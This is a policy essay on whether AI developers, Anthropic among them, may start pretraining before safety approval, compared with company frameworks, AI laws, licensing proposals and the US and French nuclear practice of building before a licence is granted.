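Starting pretraining at risk would have saved only time. Anthropic could have begun in November, continued the safety work alongside pretraining, and agreed to scrap the model if that work fell short. If the alignment work had fallen short, the loss might have been mostly financial. Had the old pretraining data proved poor, Anthropic could have scrapped the model and trained another. It would not have needed the new reinforcement learning environments until pretraining was over.

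Weight security is a stronger reason to wait, because scrapping the model in January would not have recovered a copy stolen in December. The company would have needed to finish its defenses before the weights became worth stealing, and it could only guess when that would be.

How much a company loses by waiting also depends on whether its rivals wait. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic felt safer slowing down because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems, and because Chinese developers were finding it harder to train their models on the output of American ones. Google was not waiting, however. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

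Amodei would reduce this disadvantage by making the rules apply to every frontier developer in the United States. He proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and limits on AI that improves itself. Under the fifth principle, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check, and that established companies would end up writing the rules.

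The limit on self-improvement would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. During that time it may still use the model for safety and security research, provided it has confirmed that internal use is safe. A fixed wait gives researchers time to study a model, but it is a weaker safeguard than a sign-off requirement if the developer can proceed without approval when it ends.

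### Risk assessments before training

Anthropic has also begun to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic carries out these assessments before more powerful training runs and that its Responsible Scaling Officer signs them off. If that is right, the company now has a check before training and an identifiable person responsible for it. But none of the new assessments appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officer has the authority to refuse a run or only confirms that the assessment was done.

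As Mathur describes it, the law that Amodei proposes would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following that framework, so the company's own assessments probably cover the same three risks.

The closest public document is Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report* (2026), which set out the company's case in August that harm from misaligned models, including unreleased ones, was unlikely. The report describes how Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment, monitors training and evaluations, and uses sandboxes. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately. A developer considering an at-risk start would need to make the same distinction, because a promise to undo the work is useful only against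 reversible harm.

Anthropic says one limitation of the report is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This is a more serious problem for an assessment made before pretraining, because the developer has to rely on forecasts. The developer should therefore state in that assessment what it expects to find at later checkpoints and which results would lead it to stop the run.

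thezvi strongly supports independent audits of such assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Evaluators working inside the developers might help, and Anthropic already has some. However, thezvi says that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has not given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because it wants to protect its intellectual property.

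### Changing the rule or making an exception

If Anthropic had wanted to train a model before its safeguards were ready, it could have kept the old pledge and signed a waiver for that one run. The waiver would have stated how far the run could go without the missing safeguards and when the permission expired, and a named person would have accepted the risk. Anthropic could also have rewritten the pledge, as it did in February, perhaps with no particular run in mind.

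If a company waives a rule for one training run, the rule still applies to the next, and the waiver records how far the company departed from its own standard and who allowed it. NASA holds one person accountable for each such decision. If the company rewrites the rule instead, nobody has to sign an exception. The new rule covers every later run, and a run that would have broken the old pledge now complies.

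Developers need to be able to revise their policies, because they wrote the early ones with little evidence about the models to come, and some of the thresholds were bound to be wrong. Anthropic made its revision publicly, which allowed critics to respond. But a company that can change a rule at any time can also change it when the rule is delaying a valuable run. An outside body could guard against this by approving revisions, or the company could at least agree that no revision would apply to a run already under review.

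Anthropic has the same freedom over its pretraining hold, since it raised its own standard in the autumn and can lower it again without anyone's permission. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalize the company's voluntary steps over time. His promise to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely is even less definite, and thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would know when that point had come.

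If pretraining begins in January, outsiders will have no obvious way to tell whether Anthropic met its higher standard. Publishing the standard before the run would let them check. If Anthropic then wanted to start before finishing some of the security work, it would have to say which part was unfinished and who had agreed to go ahead without it.

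## What company frameworks, laws and licensing proposals allow before approval

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind and Meta explain in some detail when work on a dangerous model may continue. Neither framework appears to have a clause that lets a team start before sign-off by accepting the financial loss in writing. Both companies have little need for such a clause, because they allow most training to go ahead without the safeguards they require for release.

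### Google DeepMind's rule for further development

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when, without extra safeguards, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping with major cyberattacks. Google DeepMind must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company has separate rules for securing a model's weights and for deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. If people could misuse a model, the company requires deployment safeguards only before external release. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, the company also requires them before high-risk internal use. It doesn't require them for further development in either case.

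Google DeepMind can keep training a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability even if the company doesn't yet have adequate safeguards for releasing it. If it never finds them, it loses the money it spent on training, the same risk OpenAI took with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Further development also depends on the security of the weights, since they can be stolen before a model is released. But Google DeepMind can accept security below its recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, none would have to improve. A waiver would at least require someone to record that the company had missed the recommended level.

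Google DeepMind does its full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, so a model might reach a critical level during training before anyone has formally checked. The company tries to catch this by testing checkpoints and setting alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

A footnote in the framework allows something closer to an early start. Google DeepMind may give a model to a small group of trusted testers without the full assessment if its governance body finds the risk acceptable even if the model has reached a dangerous level. This is a careful way to postpone a test because the approvers have to allow for the worst result, but they are still accepting a safety risk. The framework also assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", whereas NASA would want one accountable person.

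### Meta's limit on development

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it updated in April with *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), is stricter about the most dangerous models. Meta rates each model's risk before safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. It can keep developing a high-risk model but may deploy it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

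Meta classes a model as critical if developing it further could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if releasing it would make one possible in a way that Meta cannot prevent. Meta will then continue development only once it has finished its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which rules out an at-risk start. Meta requires this partly because security tight enough for such a model would keep out many of the people who need to work on it.

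Meta's rules allow cost to limit a safety measure. For critical models, Meta promises controls against theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The rule for high-risk models has no such qualification, so the weaker promise applies to the more dangerous models. This may be a drafting accident, but it is worrying and worth fixing.

Meta also allows "controlled deployments", in which a limited percentage of users try a model before its general release. If the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in areas of catastrophic risk than earlier ones, Meta first carries out a preliminary assessment. It publishes the full safety report with the general release, so some members of the public use the model before then and bear part of the risk if the preliminary assessment was wrong. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides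 on deployment, so at least an identifiable person can be held responsible.

### Laws that require notice but not permission

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold for systemic risk or the developer learns that it will. The developer does not need permission to train the model, so the question of starting before approval does not arise.

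The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, comes closer to a gate. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), it requires developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people might get around. For example, a developer that considers a score of 80 on a test of hacking skill unacceptable might set the limit at 65, in case the test underestimates the model.

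In a report on the model, developers must also give their reasons for deploying it. A company's willingness to write off the model could hardly be one of those reasons, because the criteria concern harm to others. But the developer itself judges whether deployment is justified, as OpenAI does under its own policy.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they do not need the state's approval before training. New York's RAISE Act takes broadly the same approach. California can also penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so any approval step the company includes in it has some legal force. A developer that wanted to start early would therefore be safer if its framework already contained a waiver clause than if it improvised an exception.

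Complying with these rules does not show that a model is safe. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for companies, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on the California law. It warned that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### A license to train

Some researchers have proposed requiring prior approval, which these laws do not require. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) gives a detailed design, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a company planned to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Salvador took that figure from a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

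The company would first report how much computing it planned to use. If that exceeded the threshold, it would apply for a Training Authorization, describing the model, its training data, the schedule, the planned use, and the security of the data centers. It would also forecast the model's performance at various checkpoints, with a margin of error for each.

A board of officials and independent experts would examine these forecasts closely, because the expected capabilities determine which safety and security measures the run needs. The company must have those measures in place when training starts, and they should be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one it expects.

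During training, the regulator would inspect the sites and compare each checkpoint with its forecast. If the company predicted a score of 60 to 70% on a test and the model scored 85%, the company would have to revise its later forecasts, and tighten safety and security if the new forecasts were for a much more capable model. In an extreme case, the board could force a pause. Salvador's example is a model that already equals the best in the world a third of the way through training, with substantial improvement still to come. The board could also pause a run if it would probably not have authorized training based on the new forecasts.

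Salvador expects companies to be encouraged to forecast accurately, because forecasting too low risks a pause and forecasting too high means paying for precautions they don't need. This incentive might not be enough. A company under pressure could reasonably gamble on a low forecast, since it would certainly have to pay for the extra precautions but might never have to pause.

While the model trained, the regulator and the company would also write the Certification Basis, a list of everything the company must demonstrate before deployment. In aviation, this planning comes before the tests begin. Salvador proposes doing it during training to save time, because a training run usually takes several months.

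The company would therefore spend heavily before it knew the full standard for deployment, and that standard could rise during training. For example, if the checkpoints suggested that the model would be able to browse the internet on its own, the regulator might require proof that it reliably obeys the files websites use to restrict automated visitors. The company would be taking a financial risk, but it would not need a waiver because the regulator has approved the training.

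After training, the company would run the agreed tests and submit results as they became available. The regulator would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones. If the model failed a requirement, the company could offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission for a narrower use. A failed application would not necessarily cost the company its whole investment. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal.

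An at-risk start in this system would mean beginning the run before the Training Authorization. Salvador does not provide for one, and it would be hard to add because the board needs the review of forecasts before the run starts, to decide how secure the run must be. The company could buy chips, prepare data and train smaller models while it waited for authorization.

A regulator might allow the company to begin with no more computing than it had used for an earlier, certified model. The regulator would also have to limit the early work by measured capability, because the same amount of computing can produce a more capable model as methods improve. Salvador points out that a small model from late 2023, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

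Salvador considers unauthorized deployment, including secret use inside the company, one of the hardest problems for the whole system. An at-risk start would make it worse, because a company with a finished but unapproved model could use it internally to recover some of the costs it had agreed to bear. Volkswagen hid its cheating on diesel emissions from regulators until 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them. Salvador therefore recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies.

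### Approval in stages

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing approval more gradually. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs. Later they would have to produce a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case covering expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans. Eventually regulators might approve runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. They could also control release.

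The middle stage most clearly leaves room for an at-risk start. If the law required a company to submit its assessment but not to wait for an answer, training could begin while independent reviewers were still reading it. The company would lose its investment if they rejected the assessment and the regulator stopped the run. Full pre-approval would rule out such a start, because Belfield thinks a run should not happen unless regulators can be assured that its risks are low enough.

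Belfield argues that assessments would add little to a company's burden, since companies already assess risks when they plan such expensive projects. That is probably true of writing the assessment, but waiting for the regulator's decision could cost far more, as Anthropic's six-week delay suggests. A regulator that wanted to avoid requests for early starts would therefore need to decide quickly.

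Governments could enforce the system by restricting access to advanced chips. A company that broke the terms of an early start might then be unable to train its current model or its next one. This would be a stronger deterrent than the loss of a single run, which a rich company might treat as a business expense.

Belfield also reports that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Companies at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing a model. A regulator that required this level would have had to refuse every large training run at the time, and companies would then have pressed for a waiver of the security requirement.

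*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster. Developers would have to show that their risks were below these limits before developing or deploying a high-risk system. In an illustrative table, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society had not prepared for. The table gives no time period. A regulator would have to add one, since a 1 in 100,000 chance per day is a much higher risk than the same chance per decade.

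The evidence would come from the model's behavior, its internal workings and how the developer trained it, together with the developer's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Before pretraining, the developer could offer evidence only about its methods, organization and experience with earlier models. If that evidence was too weak, the developer could not start pretraining, because the limits apply to development as well as deployment.

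### No common standard for acceptable risk

These proposals depend on someone being able to decide when a risk is low enough. Other industries use numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation guidance that failures preventing a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

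AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These can show that a model is able to help with an attack, but they don't measure how likely the attack is or how many people it would harm. Some developers use thresholds to decide when to stop development or release, and others use them to decide which safeguards to add. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulators ask for and rarely explain how to combine separate risks into one decision. Little is known about how developers decide on internal deployment.

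Risk managers in other fields use separate methods for financial and safety risk. For financial risk, they can estimate an organization's risk-bearing capacity, which is how much it can lose without endangering its stability or long-term goals. For safety risk, they often require the organization to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer could use its risk-bearing capacity to limit its financial exposure from an early start, but that limit would not measure the danger to others. Ziosi and colleagues exclude accepting or transferring a risk from their account of mitigation because neither reduces harm.

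Developers may also use different baselines, comparing a new model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. Google DeepMind considers the added risk of releasing a model likely to be low if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but total risk can rise steadily while each new model looks only slightly riskier than the last.

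A moving baseline would also make refusal less final for a developer that started at risk. If its model failed the review, the developer could keep the model, wait for a competitor to release something equally dangerous, and then ask for approval again.

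## Nuclear construction before the licence is granted

Most licensing proposals for AI would make a developer wait for approval before training a very large model. US federal law has similarly prohibited companies from building a nuclear reactor without permission since the 1950s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, lets companies begin some work before it decides whether to approve the reactor.

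A limited work authorization lets a company lay foundations before it has permission to build the rest of the plant. A preliminary amendment request let the builder of two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, install a changed design while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was still reviewing the change. In both cases the company bears the loss if the NRC later refuses approval.

### What counts as construction

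A company needs permission only for work that the regulations define as construction. The eCFR's *§ 50.10 License required; limited work authorization*, the government's online text of the rule, defines construction as driving piles, preparing the ground, placing backfill, concrete or permanent retaining walls in an excavation, laying foundations, and assembling or testing parts in their final position. These activities count only if they are for parts of the plant that matter to safety or security, such as equipment that limits an accident, anything whose failure could disable that equipment or trigger an emergency shutdown, fire protection, and on-site emergency facilities.

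A company can still do a great deal without asking permission. It can drill test holes, clear and grade the land, dig the hole for the reactor building, and put up fences, offices, warehouses and a concrete-mixing plant. It can build roads, railroad spurs and transmission lines. It can also buy components, or make them anywhere except their final position, so it can order a reactor vessel (the steel container that holds the core) years before it has a license. At Flamanville in France, the owner installed the vessel before it was approved.

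A company needs permission to pour concrete for a reactor building but not to dig the hole, because a badly dug hole is easy to see and correct. Concrete covers the steel inside it, and a mistake there could weaken the building for its whole life.

The nuclear industry pushed for this line. According to the NRC's *Limited work authorizations for nuclear power plants* (2007), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked in 2006 for permission to do work unrelated to safety without prior authorization, and for faster approval of early work that did affect safety. According to the same document, companies needed to start some of the non-safety work up to two years earlier to shorten the time between deciding to apply for a licence and selling electricity.

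In 2007 the NRC defined construction to cover all work with a "reasonable nexus to radiological health and safety", or to national security. It reasoned that the definition should match its legal authority, so that companies would not need its permission for work outside that authority.

### Foundations before the permit

A limited work authorization covers piles, ground preparation, backfill, concrete and retaining walls within the excavation, and the foundation. It does not let a company build the reactor building's walls or install its equipment. Each authorization lists the activities the holder may perform.

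The company still has to show that the early work is safe. Its application must include a safety analysis report showing that the design of the parts it wants to start building meets every relevant technical requirement. If it is starting with the foundation, for example, the report can leave out the control room but must address everything the NRC requires of the foundation.

Before issuing the authorization, the NRC must also publish a final environmental impact statement for the work. The director of its reactor office must then find that the work meets the applicable standards, that the company is technically qualified, and that there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection to public health and safety". The foundation therefore has its own safety approval. This strictness makes sense because reinforcing steel under concrete, like a heat-treated aircraft part, is hard to check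 afterwards.

If opponents contest the application at a hearing, the presiding officer must find that no unresolved safety issue gives good cause to withhold the authorization. The NRC's *Increased flexibility in the mandatory hearing process* (2026), which took effect on May 15, narrowed the role of hearings. Nuclear News' *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) explains that the regulations' references to hearings now mean only contested ones. If nobody objects to an early foundation, the director alone makes the safety decision. This saves time but removes an independent check on the applications that attract the least outside attention.

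Contested cases should move faster too. Under a rule for proceedings announced on or after December 3, 2026, disputes over a limited work authorization will usually follow a 12-month schedule, and disputes over a construction permit an 18-month one, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A company that files both applications together and has to defend both might therefore gain only about six months by starting early. The NRC has nevertheless kept limited work authorizations in its new licensing framework for advanced reactors, in eCFR's *§ 53.1327 Authorization to conduct limited work authorization activities*.

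### At the applicant's risk

The regulation makes all work under the authorization "entirely at the risk of the applicant". The authorization also has no bearing on whether the NRC later grants the construction permit or license, except for matters the agency settled when it approved the early work. Without that exception, the NRC would have to review the same foundation work twice.

The rule also deals directly with sunk-cost pressure. The environmental impact statement for the full license may not address the money the company has already spent, and the presiding officer in a contested hearing may not consider it. Suppose a company has spent $200 million on a foundation when a better site comes to light. Without the rule, it could argue that moving would waste the $200 million. Under the rule, the NRC has to compare the two sites as if the foundation had cost nothing. Officials will still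 know the foundation is there, but they cannot use the money spent on it to justify their decision.

The company must submit a plan for restoring the site, called redress, with its application. If it abandons the project, or the NRC revokes the authorization or refuses the license, it must begin redress within a reasonable time and finish within 18 months. Requiring the plan at the start is sensible, since a company that has just been refused a license has little interest in designing a cleanup.

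The rule limits what a company may build but not how much it may spend on the permitted work. It also doesn't require the company to set money aside to restore the site. If the company went bankrupt after being refused a licence, someone else might have to pay for the restoration or live with the abandoned foundation.

### Kemmerer's early start

TerraPower, a reactor developer, used a different route for its plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It applied for a construction permit in March 2024. That September, it asked the NRC to excuse it from some requirements in 50.10 (*Exemption Request Associated with Construction of the Natrium Energy Island*, 2024). The energy island is the part of the plant that stores the reactor's heat in molten salt and turns it into electricity.

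In May 2025, almost ten months before the construction permit, the NRC (2025) granted an exemption for a limited set of the energy island's structures and equipment. TerraPower could drive piles, install foundations, and assemble and test these parts while the NRC continued to review the whole plant. This waiver permitted more than a limited work authorization, which would have covered work only up to the foundations.

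The NRC could allow more here because the reactor does not depend on the energy island to stay safe. Heat passes through an intermediate loop to the salt, and the turbines are separate from the reactor. The NRC does not expect their failure to affect reactor safety, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. Chris Levesque, TerraPower's chief executive, said that roughly two-thirds of the plant falls under Wyoming's authority instead of the NRC's. TerraPower had designed the plant so that it could begin much of the work without touching the dangerous part, which is a far better way to save time than arguing that a dangerous part will probably be safe.

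The NRC authorized the construction permit on March 4, 2026, after a technical review that took nine months less than the agency first estimated. TerraPower began construction the following month (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). Because the permit was granted, the company never had to write off its early work. Kemmerer is therefore good evidence that an early start can be useful, but it doesn't show how well a company would cope with a refusal.

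TerraPower still faces a larger risk, because it will spend about five years building a reactor that the NRC could refuse to let it use. The commissioners stressed that the permit "does not constitute approval of the design", and the company needs a separate operating license before it can run the plant. It expects to finish building by the end of February 2031. It must then submit a final safety analysis report that reflects the plant as built, and the NRC must decide whether the plant can operate safely.

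The company shares that risk with taxpayers. The US Department of Energy has offered up to $2 billion towards the project's cost. If the plant never runs, taxpayers could lose much of that money, even though under the regulations early work is at the applicant's risk.

### Permission that comes with the application

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let some companies start construction much earlier. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, responds to an executive order by President Trump to overhaul the agency's rules. The public had until August 31 to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal was apparently still pending in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalized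 under the order.

The proposal would narrow the definition of construction to parts whose safety function could suffer from the way a company builds them. For other parts, the NRC thinks operating requirements should be enough. Emergency facilities, for example, would drop out of the definition because the company has to test them in an exercise before the plant operates, which should reveal any problems in time to fix them. This distinction is more useful than whether a part has some connection to safety, because it focuses approval on work where mistakes might remain uncorrected when the plant starts operating.

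The weak point is that applicants would classify the parts themselves. The NRC encourages companies to discuss their classifications before they start building, and it could still impose operating requirements on a part later. But a company on a tight schedule would have a reason to classify a doubtful part as harmless, and the NRC might not notice the error until the part was installed.

The proposal also includes a general license, which would let any company that meets its conditions begin building as soon as the NRC accepted its application for review (docketed it). The company would have to use a design that had already been built under NRC oversight and put into operation, and whose general safety questions the NRC had settled for later plants. The site would have to fall within limits set for that design, such as the strength of the earthquakes it can withstand.

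The company would also need its other permits and a redress plan, and it would have to admit NRC inspectors. It could not install the reactor vessel, the reactor coolant system, or the associated systems that control the nuclear reaction and remove heat. As with a limited work authorization, the work would be entirely at the company's risk and would not affect the license decision.

Nuclear News summarizes the general license as covering parts that are not significant for safety. The NRC's text is broader, because a company would need no license at all for parts outside the new definition of construction. The general license would matter only for parts inside that definition, some of which affect safety. The NRC would allow this work before examining the individual plant, relying on its experience with an earlier plant of the same design. That is reasonable for the fifth copy of a proven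 reactor. The proposal excludes designs that nobody has yet built and operated, for which this approach would be reckless.

### Changing the design at Vogtle

Southern Nuclear had a combined license for each of Vogtle units 3 and 4, which allowed it to build the unit and, subject to later checks, operate it. The company had to follow the approved design and accompanying commitments, which the NRC calls the licensing basis. Engineers were still finishing details of that design during construction, and many of their changes required a license amendment.

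Some changes needed an amendment even though nobody thought they were dangerous. A builder using an NRC-certified standard reactor design cannot change certain protected information in it without the agency's approval, whatever the reason. The builder might then have to stop work for months over a minor detail.

The NRC responded with the preliminary amendment request, a process it wrote into the licences as a condition. Under the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance on Changes during Construction Under 10 CFR Part 52*, the company first evaluates whether a change needs approval. If it does, the company files a full amendment request and can also file a preliminary request to begin the work while the NRC reviews the amendment.

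In the preliminary request, the company describes the change under oath and gives the date by which it wants an answer. It explains why the change raises no significant hazard, which legally means that the change would not make an accident significantly more likely or more severe, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a safety margin. It must also explain why the change needs no environmental review and how the change would affect the later inspections that show whether the company built the plant correctly.

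NRC staff check these points but do not decide whether the change is technically sound. They also compare the preliminary request with the amendment request, because the early work can be narrower than the proposed amendment but cannot go beyond it. Otherwise the company could install something that the NRC was not reviewing.

If the staff are satisfied, the NRC sends a letter of no objection. The company may install and test the changed part only after it receives this letter. In the letter, the NRC makes clear that it has not approved the amendment and records the company's acknowledgment that it will return the plant to its licensing basis if the NRC denies the amendment. If the NRC objects, it can still approve the amendment later, but the company has to wait for that approval before installing the part.

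The NRC must decide on the amendment before the company completes the affected inspections and reports the results, so the plant cannot be finished with a change still awaiting a decision. If the NRC approves the amendment, the company updates its safety documents to match what it built. If not, the company must remove or rebuild the part at its own expense.

At Vogtle, the NRC let the company install a part while the agency was still deciding whether the part's design was acceptable. This was an at-risk start in the full sense, unlike work under a limited work authorization, which the NRC issues only after deciding that the early foundation is safe.

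### Valves, floors and the slab under the reactor

On October 19, 2018, Southern Nuclear asked to go ahead with a change to reduce noise from a power-operated relief valve, which opens to release pressure. The NRC's *Notice of No Objection for Preliminary Amendment Request* (2018) is dated eleven days later. Southern Nuclear could then do the work while the NRC reviewed the amendment in detail. If the NRC had denied the amendment, the company would have had to restore the approved valve arrangement.

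Undoing the work would have been much harder in an earlier case. Southern Nuclear received the license for unit 3 in February 2012. Less than six months later, it asked to revise the concrete and steel in the basemat, the thick slab beneath the reactor buildings, according to its *Preliminary Amendment Request (PAR)*. A further request concerned the slab's shear reinforcement, the steel bars that help it resist being cut through under load. Southern Nuclear planned to start pouring the concrete on March 6, 2013, and asked the NRC to answer by January 28. The NRC had already accepted the related amendment request for review, according to the *Preliminary Amendment Request (PAR)* for the shear reinforcement.

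An answer by the requested date would have left the company about five weeks before the concrete pour. Workers could have removed the reinforcing bars before then, but returning to the approved design afterwards could have meant breaking up the slab under the reactor. The company therefore had good reason to want the amendment settled before the pour, even if it had permission to proceed. The guidance treats a valve and a foundation alike here, but it would have been better to require more evidence before a step so expensive to reverse.

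Southern Nuclear also cited its schedule when it asked for an answer by July 31, 2012, on changes to CA-20, a large structural module. It warned that a later answer would delay the module and all the work that depended on it. Avoiding that delay is a fair reason to ask for an early start, but the warning also meant that the agency's staff knew how much inconvenience an objection would cause.

The NRC scrutinised these requests. Southern Nuclear sent three versions of its request for the floors of the auxiliary building between June 14 and July 5, 2016, before the NRC issued its *Notice of No Objection for Preliminary Amendment Request*. In another case, the company wanted to set the first ring of the lower containment vessel (the steel shell around the reactor) while the NRC reviewed a change involving the heat conductivity of a coating. The NRC noted that the company had to explain in a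 second letter how the change related to that work.

The NRC does not seem to have published a total number of requests, but the surviving letters show at least one in every year from 2012 to 2018. The request numbers are a poor guide to the total because many repeat the number of the related amendment. A single amendment could also support more than one early start. In August 2017, for example, the NRC received a follow-up request under an amendment about burst pipes and flooding.

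There is no known case of the NRC formally objecting to a preliminary request at Vogtle, or denying an amendment and making the company undo its work. Southern Nuclear may have asked only for changes it was confident the NRC would accept. NRC staff may also have resolved problems informally, because the guidance encourages companies to talk to them first and lets a company correct or withdraw a deficient request. A more troubling possibility is that the NRC found it harder to refuse once the work was in place. The company's written duty to undo the work was clear, but there is no public evidence of how this would have worked with a finished slab.

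Unlike the rule on limited work authorizations, the Vogtle guidance does not forbid the NRC to consider sunk costs. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League raised a related concern about a 2015 request to change structures inside the plant. It objected that Southern Nuclear could make the change before the public had finished commenting and the NRC had completed a thorough review. The group was right that this weakens public comment. Opponents could still persuade the NRC to deny the amendment, but they would be asking it to have work torn out that was already done.

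In 2016, after four years of using the existing process, Southern Nuclear proposed an even faster route, an "interim amendment request" that it said would reduce the administrative burden on both sides. According to the NRC (2018) notice of the proposal's withdrawal, the company meant to use it when it found that construction did not match the licensing basis but the difference had little or no safety significance. In some cases this would have come close to asking permission for a mistake after making it. Southern Nuclear withdrew the proposal before the NRC ruled on it.

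### The gate at fuel loading

Both arrangements are tolerable because a reactor without fuel has no radioactive core to melt or leak, so it cannot have a nuclear accident. Even fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. The most dangerous material forms inside the fuel once the reactor starts splitting atoms. Construction can still injure workers or send muddy water into streams, so building sites have other safety and environmental rules.

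Neither a limited work authorization nor a preliminary amendment request allows a company to load fuel into the reactor. At Kemmerer, TerraPower will need its operating license first. At Vogtle, section 52.103(g) of the regulations required the NRC to find that the plant met all the acceptance criteria in its license before Southern Nuclear could load fuel. Preliminary amendment requests were available only before that finding. Loading fuel makes a chain reaction possible, so it is the natural point at which to require final approval. AI training has no equally clear point at which the main danger begins.

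The NRC made the finding for unit 3 in August 2022, more than nine years after the planned start of the basemat pour. During those years, a defective part could cost Southern Nuclear a lot of money but could not expose the public to radiation. This left time for the NRC to finish its reviews and for the company to correct the problems inspectors found.

The gate protects the public only from defects found before the fuel arrives. A final inspection can find a crack in a visible wall, but missing steel inside a slab may go unnoticed until an earthquake. Inspectors therefore have to see some work as it happens and know which design to check it against. The preliminary requests helped because they showed inspectors where the plant would differ from its approved documents. If a company installed something different from what it had described, inspectors could check the plant against the wrong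 drawings.

Refusal is also most expensive at this stage, because the company has by then paid for an entire power plant. The limited work rule bans considering sunk costs only in the earlier decision on the construction permit or combined license. A combined license helps at the end because it already contains the inspections, tests and acceptance criteria that the finished plant must satisfy. The NRC has to decide whether the plant meets those criteria, which do not include the billions spent on it.

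## The Flamanville reactor vessel, installed before its approval

The French nuclear safety authority (ASN, since 2025 ASNR) came much closer to having to reject an installed part than the regulator at Vogtle, which apparently never had to. In January 2014 EDF, France's main electricity company, installed the reactor vessel of its new Flamanville 3 plant in Normandy before ASN had ruled on whether the vessel met the rules. Tests later that year showed that the steel in its head and bottom probably contained too much carbon. ASN eventually accepted the vessel with conditions, and critics suspect it did so because removing the vessel would have cost too much.

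### How the vessel came to be in place

Areva, whose reactor business is now called Framatome, made the vessel. Its Creusot Forge plant forged the head (the removable lid) and the domed bottom in 2006 and 2007. *Le contrôle des équipements sous pression nucléaires* (Le Déaut, Bataille and Sido, 2015) is the record of a parliamentary hearing at which EDF, Areva and ASN explained what happened next.

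French rules from 2005 required the steel to absorb at least 60 joules in an impact test, in which a swinging hammer breaks a small notched bar. Areva had tested the zones it would weld or coat, where the steel absorbed up to 180 or 200 joules. The authorities formally specified that every part of the vessel had to meet the standard only in 2011, after the forging. In late 2012, at ASN's request, Areva proposed testing the center of a similar head.

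EDF installed the vessel before it had the results. Workers finished lowering it into its pit on January 24, 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Vessel installed at French EPR*. ASN's concerns about the crane had delayed the lift by a few weeks. Both companies knew that the vessel still needed approval, since the trade site Enerzine had reported in 2011 that ASN would rule on its conformity at the end of manufacture.

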